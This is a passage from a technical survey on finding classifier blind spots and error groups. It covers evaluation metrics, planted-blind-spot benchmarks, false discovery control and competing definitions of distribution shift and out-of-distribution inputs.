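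$$\text{misprediction coherence} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log L}$$

Here L is the number of classes and H is the entropy of the predicted labels, which measures how evenly they are spread. The score is 1 if every member receives the same wrong label and 0 if the labels are spread evenly over all the classes. The other part measures how close the members are to their group's centre, and a penalty lowers the rank of very small groups. The ten zebra images could score highly on both parts, because neither part uses the 90 correct predictions.

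To find out whether a cluster marks a blind spot, a developer has to turn it into a rule that doesn't depend on whether the prediction was right, such as "contains a zebra and a person". The developer then applies the rule to data that the search didn't use, counts correct predictions as well as errors, and compares the resulting accuracy with accuracy on the rest of the data. Correct predictions also help show where a blind spot ends, as Bansal and Weld point out.

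The rule can also be too narrow. Suppose the classifier fails on all 200 zebra images in a dataset, and a search returns only the 80 that include people. Plumb and colleagues measure how well a returned group Ψ̂ matches a true blind spot Ψ with two ratios:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat\Psi \cap \Psi|}{|\hat\Psi|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat\Psi \cap \Psi|}{|\Psi|}$$

All 80 images are in the true blind spot, so the precision is 1, but the blind spot contains 200 images, so the recall is only 0.4. A developer who read only the description of the returned group would think the people in the images caused the errors. If the search also returned "zebras without people", the two groups together would cover the whole blind spot, and Plumb and colleagues would count it as found.

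### Which definition to use

A hospital reviewing individual misdiagnoses should count confident errors, because a missed tumour matters whether or not other missed tumours resemble it.

Defining a blind spot as a region is more useful when searching with few labels, because finding one confident error can then help locate others, even if nobody can say what the errors have in common.

Developers who plan to fix a classifier by collecting data need Plumb and colleagues' definition, or Eyuboglu and colleagues' version with a margin, because they can ask a photographer for white dogs or a hospital for X-rays without chest drains, but not for images at a set of coordinates. The same definition suits an audit of whether a system works equally well for different groups of people, provided the auditor also sets a minimum accuracy. Otherwise, a system that performs equally badly for every group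 would pass.

An error slice works best when predictions can be partly right. If an object detector draws a box that covers most of a bicycle, a loss can measure how far off the box is, whereas counting errors would require an arbitrary cut-off. Yu and colleagues' method needs only the loss for each input, so it isn't limited to classifiers.

None of the four definitions is enough to decide whether people can rely on the confidence scores. To decide that, a developer needs to compare actual with expected errors in each group, as described earlier.

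## Evidence that errors form coherent groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume in their search that confident errors cluster in groups that the available features can describe. Even if they do, a developer still needs to know whether a group returned by a program is a real blind spot. Both points are hard to test because nobody has a list of an ordinary classifier's blind spots. Some researchers therefore create the blind spots themselves.

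### Planted blind spots

In 2022, Plumb and colleagues published SpotCheck, a program that generates simple pictures of shapes and trains classifiers to decide whether each picture contains a square. Other features vary, such as the presence and colour of a circle, whether a shape has stripes and whether the background is grey. A blind spot is a set of pictures that share a combination of features, such as having both a square and a circle.

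SpotCheck plants a blind spot by mislabeling every training and validation picture in it and labeling the rest correctly. In this example, the classifier learns to answer "no square" whenever a square appears with a circle. The test pictures all have correct labels, so these answers count as errors. The researchers confirmed that the classifiers were about 99% accurate outside their blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

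The training set contained the same kinds of pictures that the classifier later got wrong, but with the wrong labels, so none of these blind spots came from missing data.

Plumb and colleagues generated 100 configurations, each with its own pictures, classifier and one to three blind spots. Each set of pictures had six to eight features, and five to seven of them defined each blind spot. Four search programs then examined test pictures that contained squares, and each program could return up to ten groups.

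A returned group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures lie inside it. A blind spot is covered if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its pictures. For M true blind spots Ψ and K returned groups Ψ̂, the two scores are

$$\text{discovery rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{recall}(\Psi_m) \ge 0.8\bigr]$$

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\Bigl[\max_m \, \text{precision}(\hat\Psi_k, \Psi_m) < 0.8\Bigr]$$

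Suppose a classifier has three blind spots and a search returns five groups. If four of the groups belong to blind spots and together cover two of the three, the discovery rate is 2/3 and the false discovery rate is 1/5.

The four programs were Barlow, Spotlight, Eyuboglu and colleagues' Domino, and Plumb and colleagues' own PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's internal representation of each picture to a point on a plane, adds the confidence score as a third coordinate and looks for clusters. The researchers also ran all four on real photographs:

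| Search program | Discovery rate, synthetic pictures | False discovery rate, synthetic pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The false discovery rates are probably lower than a developer should expect in practice. The classifiers made almost no errors outside their blind spots, so a search had few stray errors to group into a false pattern. The researchers also left out every configuration in which a search method covered no blind spot, so returning only false groups didn't raise that method's average rate.

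Many of the failures came from merging two or more blind spots into one group. When a classifier had more blind spots, all four programs covered a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. That matters because earlier tests had mostly used classifiers with a single blind spot.

The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. In one configuration, the classifier had to detect animals, and the planted blind spots were zebras and "elephants with people". Wrong labels didn't always produce the intended blind spots, so the researchers kept only the 65 of 90 configurations in which they did. They also lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5. Even so, the best program found fewer than half of the planted blind spots. The researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate, because a classifier trained on real photographs may have blind spots that nobody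 planted, and a returned group that matches none of the planted ones could be one of these.

The same gap affects newer tests. Konforti and colleagues tested their 2026 method, which groups errors by the concepts a classifier predicts, on four collections with known weak groups. In one collection, which contains photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, landbirds over water are a known weak group. For each known group, the researchers took the best-matching group the method returned and checked how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the known group. In one comparison on the bird photographs, the average share was 83% for their method and 62% for Domino. Across all the images in the matched groups, the shares were 76% and 24%, so Domino's ten most typical images were a misleading guide to the rest.

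Neither score counts returned groups that match no known group, and the researchers judged those only by looking at examples. In one such group, from a task of adding two handwritten digits, the classifier read a 3 on the right as a 2. This looks like a real weakness, but nobody measured how many of the other unmatched groups were real weaknesses. Even the known groups need careful interpretation, since the classifier labelled about 80% of landbirds over water correctly. The method also needs a classifier trained on labelled concepts, and many datasets lack those labels.

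### What people make of a returned group

In ordinary use, a person has to look at the images in each group a program returns and work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs without planting any errors, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each program returned four groups per object, for 20 groups per program. As a baseline, the researchers made another 20 groups from randomly chosen photographs in which the network had missed the object.

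The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. For each kind of object, they first saw 40 random photographs and the network's average accuracy. They then saw the top 20 photographs in each group, with red borders around those in which the network had missed the object. They described where the network did badly, selected the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard the group was to describe. Participants didn't know which method had produced a group. Three people described each group, giving 180 descriptions.

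To check a description, the researchers collected up to 40 photographs that fitted it. They counted it as correct if the network's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough photographs, at least 15, to check 136 of the descriptions:

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
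|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

In the share of correct descriptions, only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

These results are fairly good evidence that a network's natural errors can form groups that people can describe. Even the 35% for random errors is hard to explain by chance. If the network is 70% accurate on an object, 15 photographs chosen at random would show a gap of more than 20 points only about 5% of the time. Participants could apparently spot some real weaknesses from a handful of unsorted errors. However, the researchers defined the checking sample as part of the data the programs had searched, so some of the photographs may have been the same errors that suggested the description.

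Descriptions of groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. For groups from the two programs, the number of photographs that fitted a description barely correlated with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs can pick out the failures from a kind of image that the network usually gets right, as in the earlier example of zebras with people.

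People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. All three participants gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the two programs, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. A description is therefore a hypothesis that the developer still has to test. The program in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) tries to collect every example that fits a given description, so that the developer can measure accuracy on the whole group.

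### Why some groups look bad by chance

Measuring accuracy on the whole group can still mislead a developer who picked that group out of hundreds. Suppose a classifier's errors are random, and the developer checks 40 groups with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The expected number of false alarms is two, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. A search program may test far more groups. For example, 20 yes-or-no properties give 760 groups defined by two properties, such as "taken at night and no people". At the same false alarm rate, about 38 of these groups would look bad by chance, on average.

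When a group is chosen for having the highest error rate, chance has probably inflated that rate, whether or not the classifier has a real weakness there. The group's error rate will usually be lower on new data.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warned that small groups are especially prone to this. Among the groups it lists from US census data, people with a capital gain of exactly 4386 or 3103 had effect sizes of 0.94 and 0.87, but these groups contained only 67 and 94 people. The 14,065 people married to a civilian had an effect size of 0.58. The small groups may be real weaknesses, but their effect sizes are much less certain.

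A standard remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all the groups an auditor flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which starts with a p-value for each group. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the group had no real connection with the errors. The auditor sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

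$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

Here q is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept. The auditor then flags the r groups with the smallest p-values. With 40 groups and q = 0.10, a group can be flagged on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0025, but ten groups are flagged together if all their p-values are at most 0.025.

### Testing candidate groups against decoys

In June 2026, *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh) proposed another remedy, a method called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long". For each property, it calculates the lift, which is the error rate on examples with the property minus the error rate on the rest. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's values among the examples. A decoy has the same number of yeses as the original but no real connection with the errors, so its lift shows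 how large a difference chance can produce.

Suppose there are L properties and K decoys. At a threshold τ, let R(τ) and D(τ) be the numbers of properties and decoys whose lift is at least τ in either direction. The estimated share of false discoveries is

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,\,R(\tau))}$$

If eight of 40 properties and ten of 200 decoys pass, the decoys' pass rate is 5%. At that rate, about two of the 40 properties would pass by luck, so the estimate is 2/8 = 0.25. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is 0.10 or less. It then tests the passing properties again on examples held back from the first test, where the lift must have the same sign and be at least 10 percentage points.

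Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions that asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find a code in linked tables. They made some questions harder by requiring three lookups between project and code instead of one. The model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of its ten properties, but five of the six involved the longer chain of lookups, so those five probably reflect a single weakness.

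On samples from two public benchmarks, however, JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested. It tested seven on 150 questions from MuSiQue and 41 on 115 questions from LongBench v2. A search program called SliceLine had found groups with error rates of 85–93% in the same LongBench answers. A developer could easily have taken these groups for blind spots.

In a separate run on LongBench v2, an apparent pattern faded. Examples with many entity phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the rest in the first half of the data, but only 5 points lower in the held-back half. The first-half p-value was 0.008, which would look convincing for a single planned test, but with 34 candidates and q = 0.10, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the smallest p-value is about 0.003.

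A null result from samples this small doesn't show that the errors have no pattern. In simulations with a real difference of 10 points, JANUS confirmed it less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be roughly 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit, for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of simulations. JANUS also showed no advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the LongBench errors so that every pattern was false, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same second test.

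### Errors that nobody planted

Larger datasets make it easier to distinguish a real group from one that appears by chance. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. A clustering program divided the test images into 15 groups. The network's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, and in 11 of them it differed significantly from its accuracy on the remaining images. Across groups based on recorded information, such as age, sex or the direction of the X-ray, accuracy ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94.

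Some of the clusters had recognisable characteristics. One, with an accuracy of 0.76, was associated with pacemakers and with X-rays taken from back to front. But the researchers' descriptions of seven of the 15 clusters include the word "unknown". Two clusters had similar recorded information but differed in accuracy by 6 points.

The cluster with the lowest accuracy is less informative than its 61% accuracy suggests. The network labelled nearly every image in it "enlarged", and the overall results imply that about 60% of all the network's "enlarged" labels were correct, so it did about as well on this cluster as on its other positive predictions. The program used the network's predictions to form the clusters, and it seems to have grouped these images by their predicted label rather than by features of the X-rays themselves.

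Errors in text generation also vary in how much they cluster. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, studied invalid outputs, such as code that would not compile. They used another language model to write filters, short programs that each catch one pattern of error. When the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in the language MLIR, it often used an operator that doesn't exist, and the three best filters caught 51.7% of its errors. Across all the models and tasks, the best three caught between 0% and 75.5% of errors, and the full sets of filters caught between 4% and 99.3%.

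A list of error patterns for one model may also be of little use for another. On the MLIR task, filters caught an average of 69.4% of errors by the model they were written for, but only 24.4% of errors by other models. In dialogue summaries, where many errors consisted of revealing someone's name, the figures were much closer, at 83.4% and 68.1%.

Errors can also form groups that have little to do with the subject of a task. *FailureScope* (2026) analysed 1,253 difficult tasks given to 18 language models. Grouping tasks by which models failed on them produced clearer clusters than grouping them by their wording. The pattern was much stronger than in 1,000 comparisons with shuffled results, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. But a developer who knows that the same models fail on a set of tasks still doesn't know what the tasks have in common, or what new examples to collect.

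### Familiar words with new meanings

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing the group before they see any errors. Wu and Xiao did this in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026), which studies how language models handle words that a document redefines. In one of their examples, a contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause tells a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that saw this clause without the definition wrongly answered that the distributor must also report use of a similar name that wasn't on the list.

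For a controlled test, the researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Before generating any text, they decided which terms would be common words with a new meaning, which would be invented words and which would keep their usual meaning. Two models then answered 456 multiple-choice questions without seeing the definitions:

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash errors | GPT-6-astra errors | How well disagreement ranked DeepSeek's errors | How well stated confidence ranked them |
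|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, redefined | 44.2% (69 of 156) | 36.5% | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Invented | 25.3% (40 of 158) | 12.7% | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| Usual meaning | 14.8% (21 of 142) | 4.2% | 0.603 | 0.644 |

DeepSeek's error rate was 29 percentage points higher for redefined words than for words in their usual meaning. That difference is nearly six standard errors if the questions are independent, though some share a word. On a larger set of 461 questions about redefined words, the error rate was lower, at 36%, but still more than double the rate for usual meanings. Unfamiliarity can't explain the pattern, because the model did better on invented words, which are the rarest.

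The last two columns show how well two signals separated wrong answers from right ones. One is how much the model's answers disagreed when the researchers asked each question ten times, and the other is the model's stated confidence. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every wrong answer looked more doubtful than every right one. For redefined words, neither signal was distinguishable from chance. In the larger set, taking the majority answer from the ten attempts still left 65% of the original errors on redefined words.

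An AUROC near 0.5 shows that the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, but not that its confidence was high. Whether these errors are unknown unknowns in the threshold sense depends on the confidence values themselves.

A language model drafted the answer keys, so some may be wrong. When two other models checked 20 of the synthetic questions, both supported the key for 18. The keys for questions based on real documents were less reliable, with 13 of 20 supported for contracts and 3 of 20 for Reddit communities. On the synthetic questions, DeepSeek agreed with the key 97% of the time once it had the definition, so bad keys are unlikely to explain much of the 29-point gap. But models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a full check by people.

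A more basic difficulty is that the correct answer depended on text the model hadn't seen. A careful person who read only the clause about reporting trademarks might well give the same wrong answer. Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the synthetic questions from 70% to 97%, but having the model first write its own explanation of the term raised it only to 71%. Incomplete input therefore caused most of the errors in this test. Retraining the model would be a poor remedy because each document can define the same word differently.

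In practice, another program often chooses which passages the model sees. When Wu and Xiao simulated this with real contracts, the chosen passages included the needed definition only 29–44% of the time. A developer who found this group of errors should therefore first make sure that definitions reach the model. In another test on contracts, supplying the definitions corrected 163 of 320 errors but also turned 83 correct answers into errors.

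The model may still be partly at fault. A lawyer who saw a capitalised term in a contract would probably look for a definition, and a better model might do the same or at least report low confidence. The multiple-choice test gave the models no way to ask for more text or decline to answer, so it can't show whether they would have. Plumb and colleagues' definition of a blind spot doesn't determine whether the model is at fault either, because it compares accuracy between groups regardless of whether each input contained enough information to answer correctly.

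## Unseen test samples, distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs

Wu and Xiao tested language models on questions that were new to the models, but errors were most common around familiar words. The newness of an input is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. The word "unseen" is also confusing because researchers use it in three senses.

### Three senses of "unseen"

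An unseen input is usually one that developers held out of training. If they shuffle 10,000 photographs of black dogs and white cats and set 2,000 aside for testing, those 2,000 are unseen, even though the classifier has trained on thousands of similar pictures. Almost every input a classifier receives in use is unseen in this sense.

The word can also refer to a kind of input absent from or rare in the training data, such as white dogs. The classifier has the right label for a white dog, but little or nothing in its training connected that label with white fur.

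In the remaining sense, a whole class is missing from the list of labels, such as frogs for the cat-and-dog classifier. Open-set recognition deals with this case.

The significance of 95% accuracy on "unseen" images therefore depends on what "unseen" means. That score would be unremarkable on held-out photographs from the same collection, but impressive on new subtypes of familiar categories, where Su and colleagues' network reached only 60.7%. It would be impossible on frogs, because a classifier that must answer "cat" or "dog" gets every frog wrong.

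A kind of input can also be missing from the training set by chance. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows a white dog. A random training set of 10,000 photographs then has a 37% chance of containing none. White dogs would still belong to the distribution, even though the classifier never trained on one. The diatom collection described earlier had similar gaps, since some species appeared only in the test set.

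### Kinds of distribution shift

Let P be the distribution of inputs X and labels Y in training, and P′ the distribution in use. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for a given input doesn't:

$$P(X) \neq P'(X), \qquad P(Y \mid X) = P'(Y \mid X)$$

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of dogs in front of grass that then receives one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists practical causes of out-of-distribution inputs, including blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers expected, and a car built for US roads but imported to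 the UK.

"Semantic shift" usually refers to new classes, but its formula varies. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the labels. On its own, that condition would also hold if dogs rose from 50% to 60% of the photographs, so they add that the new inputs must not share any labels with the training data. The central case is a class k that occurs only in use:

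$$P(Y = k) = 0, \qquad P'(Y = k) > 0$$

Tamang and colleagues' formula fits this case badly. If the training distribution contains no frogs, the probability of a label given a photograph of a frog is undefined there, so there is nothing to compare. The formula works better when a label's meaning changes. For example, if doctors revise the definition of a disease, the same scan may need a different label. Hodge and colleagues call this a concept shift and distinguish it from the arrival of a new class.

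In a subgroup shift, the population consists of the same groups in different proportions. Let π_g be the share of group g in training and π′_g its share in use. Then

$$P(X,Y) = \sum_g \pi_g \, P(X,Y \mid G=g), \qquad P'(X,Y) = \sum_g \pi'_g \, P(X,Y \mid G=g)$$

and at least one share differs. The inputs and labels within each group have the same distribution as before.

If the input always reveals the group, as a photograph reveals a dog's colour, a subgroup shift is a kind of covariate shift. Otherwise, it can also change the right prediction for a given input. In the mathematics course discussed earlier, some students skip the videos because they already know the material. If 80% of the students who skip them know the material and pass, and the rest fail, "pass" is a sensible prediction for this group. If only 20% of those who skip them in the next intake know the material, "fail" is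 the better prediction for the same behaviour.

### Shifts in a population and verdicts on one input

Distribution shift is a difference between two populations, so a single input, such as one photograph, can't be shifted in this sense. The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is ambiguous because researchers apply it both to whole datasets and to single inputs. *Explanation Shift* (2023) calls a new dataset out-of-distribution if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, and Tamang and colleagues also apply the term to the test data as a whole.

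Work on OOD detection usually needs a verdict on each input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a hypothesis test with a sample of one. The null hypothesis is that the input x came from the training distribution P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution Q. A detector computes a score φ(x) and rejects the null hypothesis if the score is too low:

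$$\text{declare } x \text{ out-of-distribution if } \varphi(x) < k$$

Someone has to choose both the score φ and the threshold k.

A population can shift without containing any OOD inputs. Suppose photographs of white dogs make up 10% of the training data and 15% of the data in deployment. A batch of 1,000 photographs from deployment would contain about 150 white dogs, compared with about 100 in a batch of the same size from the training distribution. That difference is more than five standard deviations, so the shift is easy to detect. But each of the 150 photographs could have come from the training distribution, so none of them is OOD.

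A detector can also flag inputs when no shift has occurred. If developers set k so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, the detector will flag about 500 of every 10,000 inputs even if the population stays the same.

### Rival criteria for an out-of-distribution input

According to *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), researchers agree that detecting OOD inputs matters but disagree on how to define them. Four criteria are common, and an input can be OOD under one but not another.

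Under one definition, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if a model estimates that the density of the training data around it is too low. This matches the everyday idea of an unusual input, but it can miss obvious faults. Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the sensor breaks and outputs a value close to 0 every time, each reading falls where the density is highest, at about 0.40, compared with 0.24 for a normal reading of 1. A density rule would accept every reading from the broken sensor, because the fault is visible only when the readings are viewed together.

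Under the new-class criterion, an input is OOD if its true class isn't one of the training classes. Yang and colleagues describe this as the mainstream view. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also adopt it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and they treat detecting wrong labels on inputs from familiar classes as a separate task, called misclassification detection. A white dog that the classifier mislabels belongs to that task, however few white dogs the training data contained.

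Other researchers count an input as out-of-distribution when conditions have changed, such as noise, rain or a different camera, even if its class is familiar. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes several detectors whose developers tested them this way, often by adding artificial disturbances to ordinary test images. Yang and colleagues call this practice controversial, because a good classifier ought to recognise a dog in the rain, and a detector that rejects the picture discards a correct answer.

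To allow for exceptions, Yang and colleagues also define OOD inputs more broadly, as those to which "the model cannot or does not want to generalize". A hospital may want a classifier to label only scans that closely match its training data, so it can treat any scan from a new machine as OOD. The definition therefore combines a policy, which the hospital can write down before training begins, with the classifier's ability to generalize, which depends on what it learned. If two networks train on the same photographs, but one relies on colour and the other on the shape of the nose, a white dog could be OOD for only one of them.

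A classifier can't be expected to recognise when an input belongs to none of its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a network only on cats and dogs doesn't teach it to recognise that an aeroplane is neither, and it may confidently label the aeroplane as one or the other.

Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the common definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data as any data from a different distribution. They warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic. For a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs, the names suggest that brightened pictures would be transformed data, photographs from another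 country's animal shelters related data, frogs complement data and computer-generated patterns synthetic data. A classifier that handles brightened pictures well may still label every frog a cat, so anyone who claims that it "handles OOD data" should specify the type.

### White dogs at 0%, 0.1% and 10%

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier trains on 10,000 photographs, and white dogs make up 10% of the photographs it receives in use. Whether a new photograph of a white dog is OOD depends on the training data and on the criterion:

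| White dogs in training | New class? | Low density? | Changed conditions? | Training accuracy of the rule "black means dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (none) | No | Yes, if the model combines species and colour | Yes | 100% |
| 0.1% (10) | No | Depends on the cut-off | Debatable | 99.9% |
| 10% (1,000) | No | No | No | 90% |

The training data contained many dogs and many white animals, but no white dogs. The density a model assigns to a photograph of a white dog therefore depends on how the model represents photographs. A model that treats species and colour as independent features would assign a fairly high density, because dogs and white animals were both common in training.

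If white dogs make up 0.1% of the training distribution, a photograph of one is in-distribution on a strict reading. A detector that rejects the least dense 1% of inputs would probably still reject it, while one that rejects only the least dense 0.01% would accept most white dogs. The classifier can keep its colour rule and make ten training errors, so white dogs can be both in-distribution and a blind spot. An ordinary test set might not reveal the blind spot, because 1,000 held-out photographs would contain one white dog on average and none 37% of the time.

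At 10%, the colour rule gets 1,000 training photographs wrong, so the training procedure will favour other features if they work better. If the classifier still mislabels a white dog, it has made an ordinary mistake on a kind of input it was trained on.

Under Yang and colleagues' broader definition, none of the three cases has a fixed answer. The developers want the classifier to label white dogs, but they can't know whether it can until they test it.

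A subgroup shift occurs when a subgroup's share of the training data differs from its share of the inputs the classifier receives in use. When white dogs make up 10% of the inputs in use, there is a shift if they make up 0% or 0.1% of the training data, but not if they make up 10% of it.

### The convex hull of the training data

Geometry might seem to offer a more objective boundary. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. With two features it looks like a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point x lies in the hull of the training points x₁ to x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

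$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

Statisticians often call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation, and they expect extrapolation to be riskier.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 features, new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull approaches 1 if the number of training points N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. The theorem is exact only in the limit, but it shows how fast the required amount of data grows. Even the tiny photographs in CIFAR, a standard image dataset, have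 3,072 dimensions.

They also checked real images, using the internal features of a network that had already trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Features used | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

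*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* reports that most test images in standard datasets lie well outside the convex hull of the training set. Yet classifiers label most of these images correctly. If "out-of-distribution" meant "outside the hull", the term would cover most test images and would no longer separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, challenges part of this. He used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, to reduce the activity of a classifier's last hidden layer to far fewer dimensions. In that smaller space, most test images lay in the hull of the training images. The two results are compatible because they concern different spaces. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that compression can affect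 whether a point appears to lie in the hull. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies in the hull of the others, but when they drew the corners in two dimensions with eight common methods, every method placed some corners among the rest.

Both papers conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a network will do well, whichever space is used. In the white dog example, suppose each animal has one coordinate for species, with 0 for cat and 1 for dog, and another for colour, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The training data contain black dogs at (1, 0), white cats at (0, 1) and brown cats with colour values between 0 and 1, so a white dog at (1, 1) lies outside the hull. Including one white dog among 10,000 training pictures would put (1, 1) inside the hull, but is unlikely to stop the classifier from relying on colour.

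### Brightness without a boundary

Guérin and colleagues give an example in which conditions change by degrees. They took the CIFAR-10 test images, which show ten kinds of object such as cats, trucks and ships, and increased the brightness. A network trained on the normal images became steadily less accurate:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | 63 |
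| 2 | 0.804 | 196 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 448 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 621 |

It isn't obvious where the images become OOD. At factor 2 the network makes three times as many errors as before, but it still classifies four in five images correctly. At factor 4 it is wrong most of the time, although random guessing among ten classes would score only 0.1. The largest drop comes between factors 2 and 3, but that only reflects the weaknesses of this particular network. Images eventually become so washed out that people may doubt whether the original labels still apply.

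Individual images don't follow the averages either. In the examples shown, the network recognises a cat at all four brightness levels but mistakes a frog for a ship at the original brightness. Under the changed-conditions criterion, the cat at brightness factor 4 would be OOD, but the frog at the original brightness wouldn't.

To make a cleaner benchmark, one group of researchers kept only images that two people had independently judged to be OOD. Guérin and colleagues reply that an image that looks strange to people needn't be difficult for a network, and that this procedure leaves out images whose status is doubtful.

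They suggest a less ambiguous definition, in which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. At a threshold of 0.75, the images at factors 3 and 4 are OOD, and at 0.90 those at factor 2 are too. They acknowledge that this definition describes a set rather than a single input and depends on the classifier. It could help an operator notice that performance has dropped over the past week, but not decide whether to accept the next photograph.

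### Intended operating conditions

Engineers who build self-driving cars and similar systems use another boundary, the operational design domain, which doesn't depend on the training data. It is the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as certain types of road and a maximum amount of rain. The engineers' safety claims apply only under those conditions.

Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic sign detector for the European market to explain how the boundary of a system's intended conditions differs from the edge of its training data. A Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions. A rare European sign is inside them, but the detector may never have learned it if there were only a few training images. Even with adequate images, the detector may fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose.

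They describe both unlearned European signs as OOD with respect to the model, though inside the design domain. This is a broader use of the term than most. If poor training settings are enough to make a sign OOD, the term covers ordinary errors on well-represented inputs. A developer could not then tell from a report of "OOD failures" whether to collect more images or train the detector differently.

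An input can also be familiar but outside the system's design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to operate. Suppose a company trains a car's vision system on pictures from both dry and rainy days, but permits the car to drive itself only when it is dry. A rainy road is then in-distribution but outside the design domain. If a car is meant to drive anywhere, its design domain includes every road, so any road on which it fails is one it was supposed to handle.

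If developers offer the cat-and-dog classifier as a tool for sorting any photograph of a cat or a dog, white dogs are within its intended conditions whether they made up 0% or 10% of the training data. Calling a misclassified white dog out-of-distribution may explain the error, but the classifier has still failed on an input it was meant to handle.

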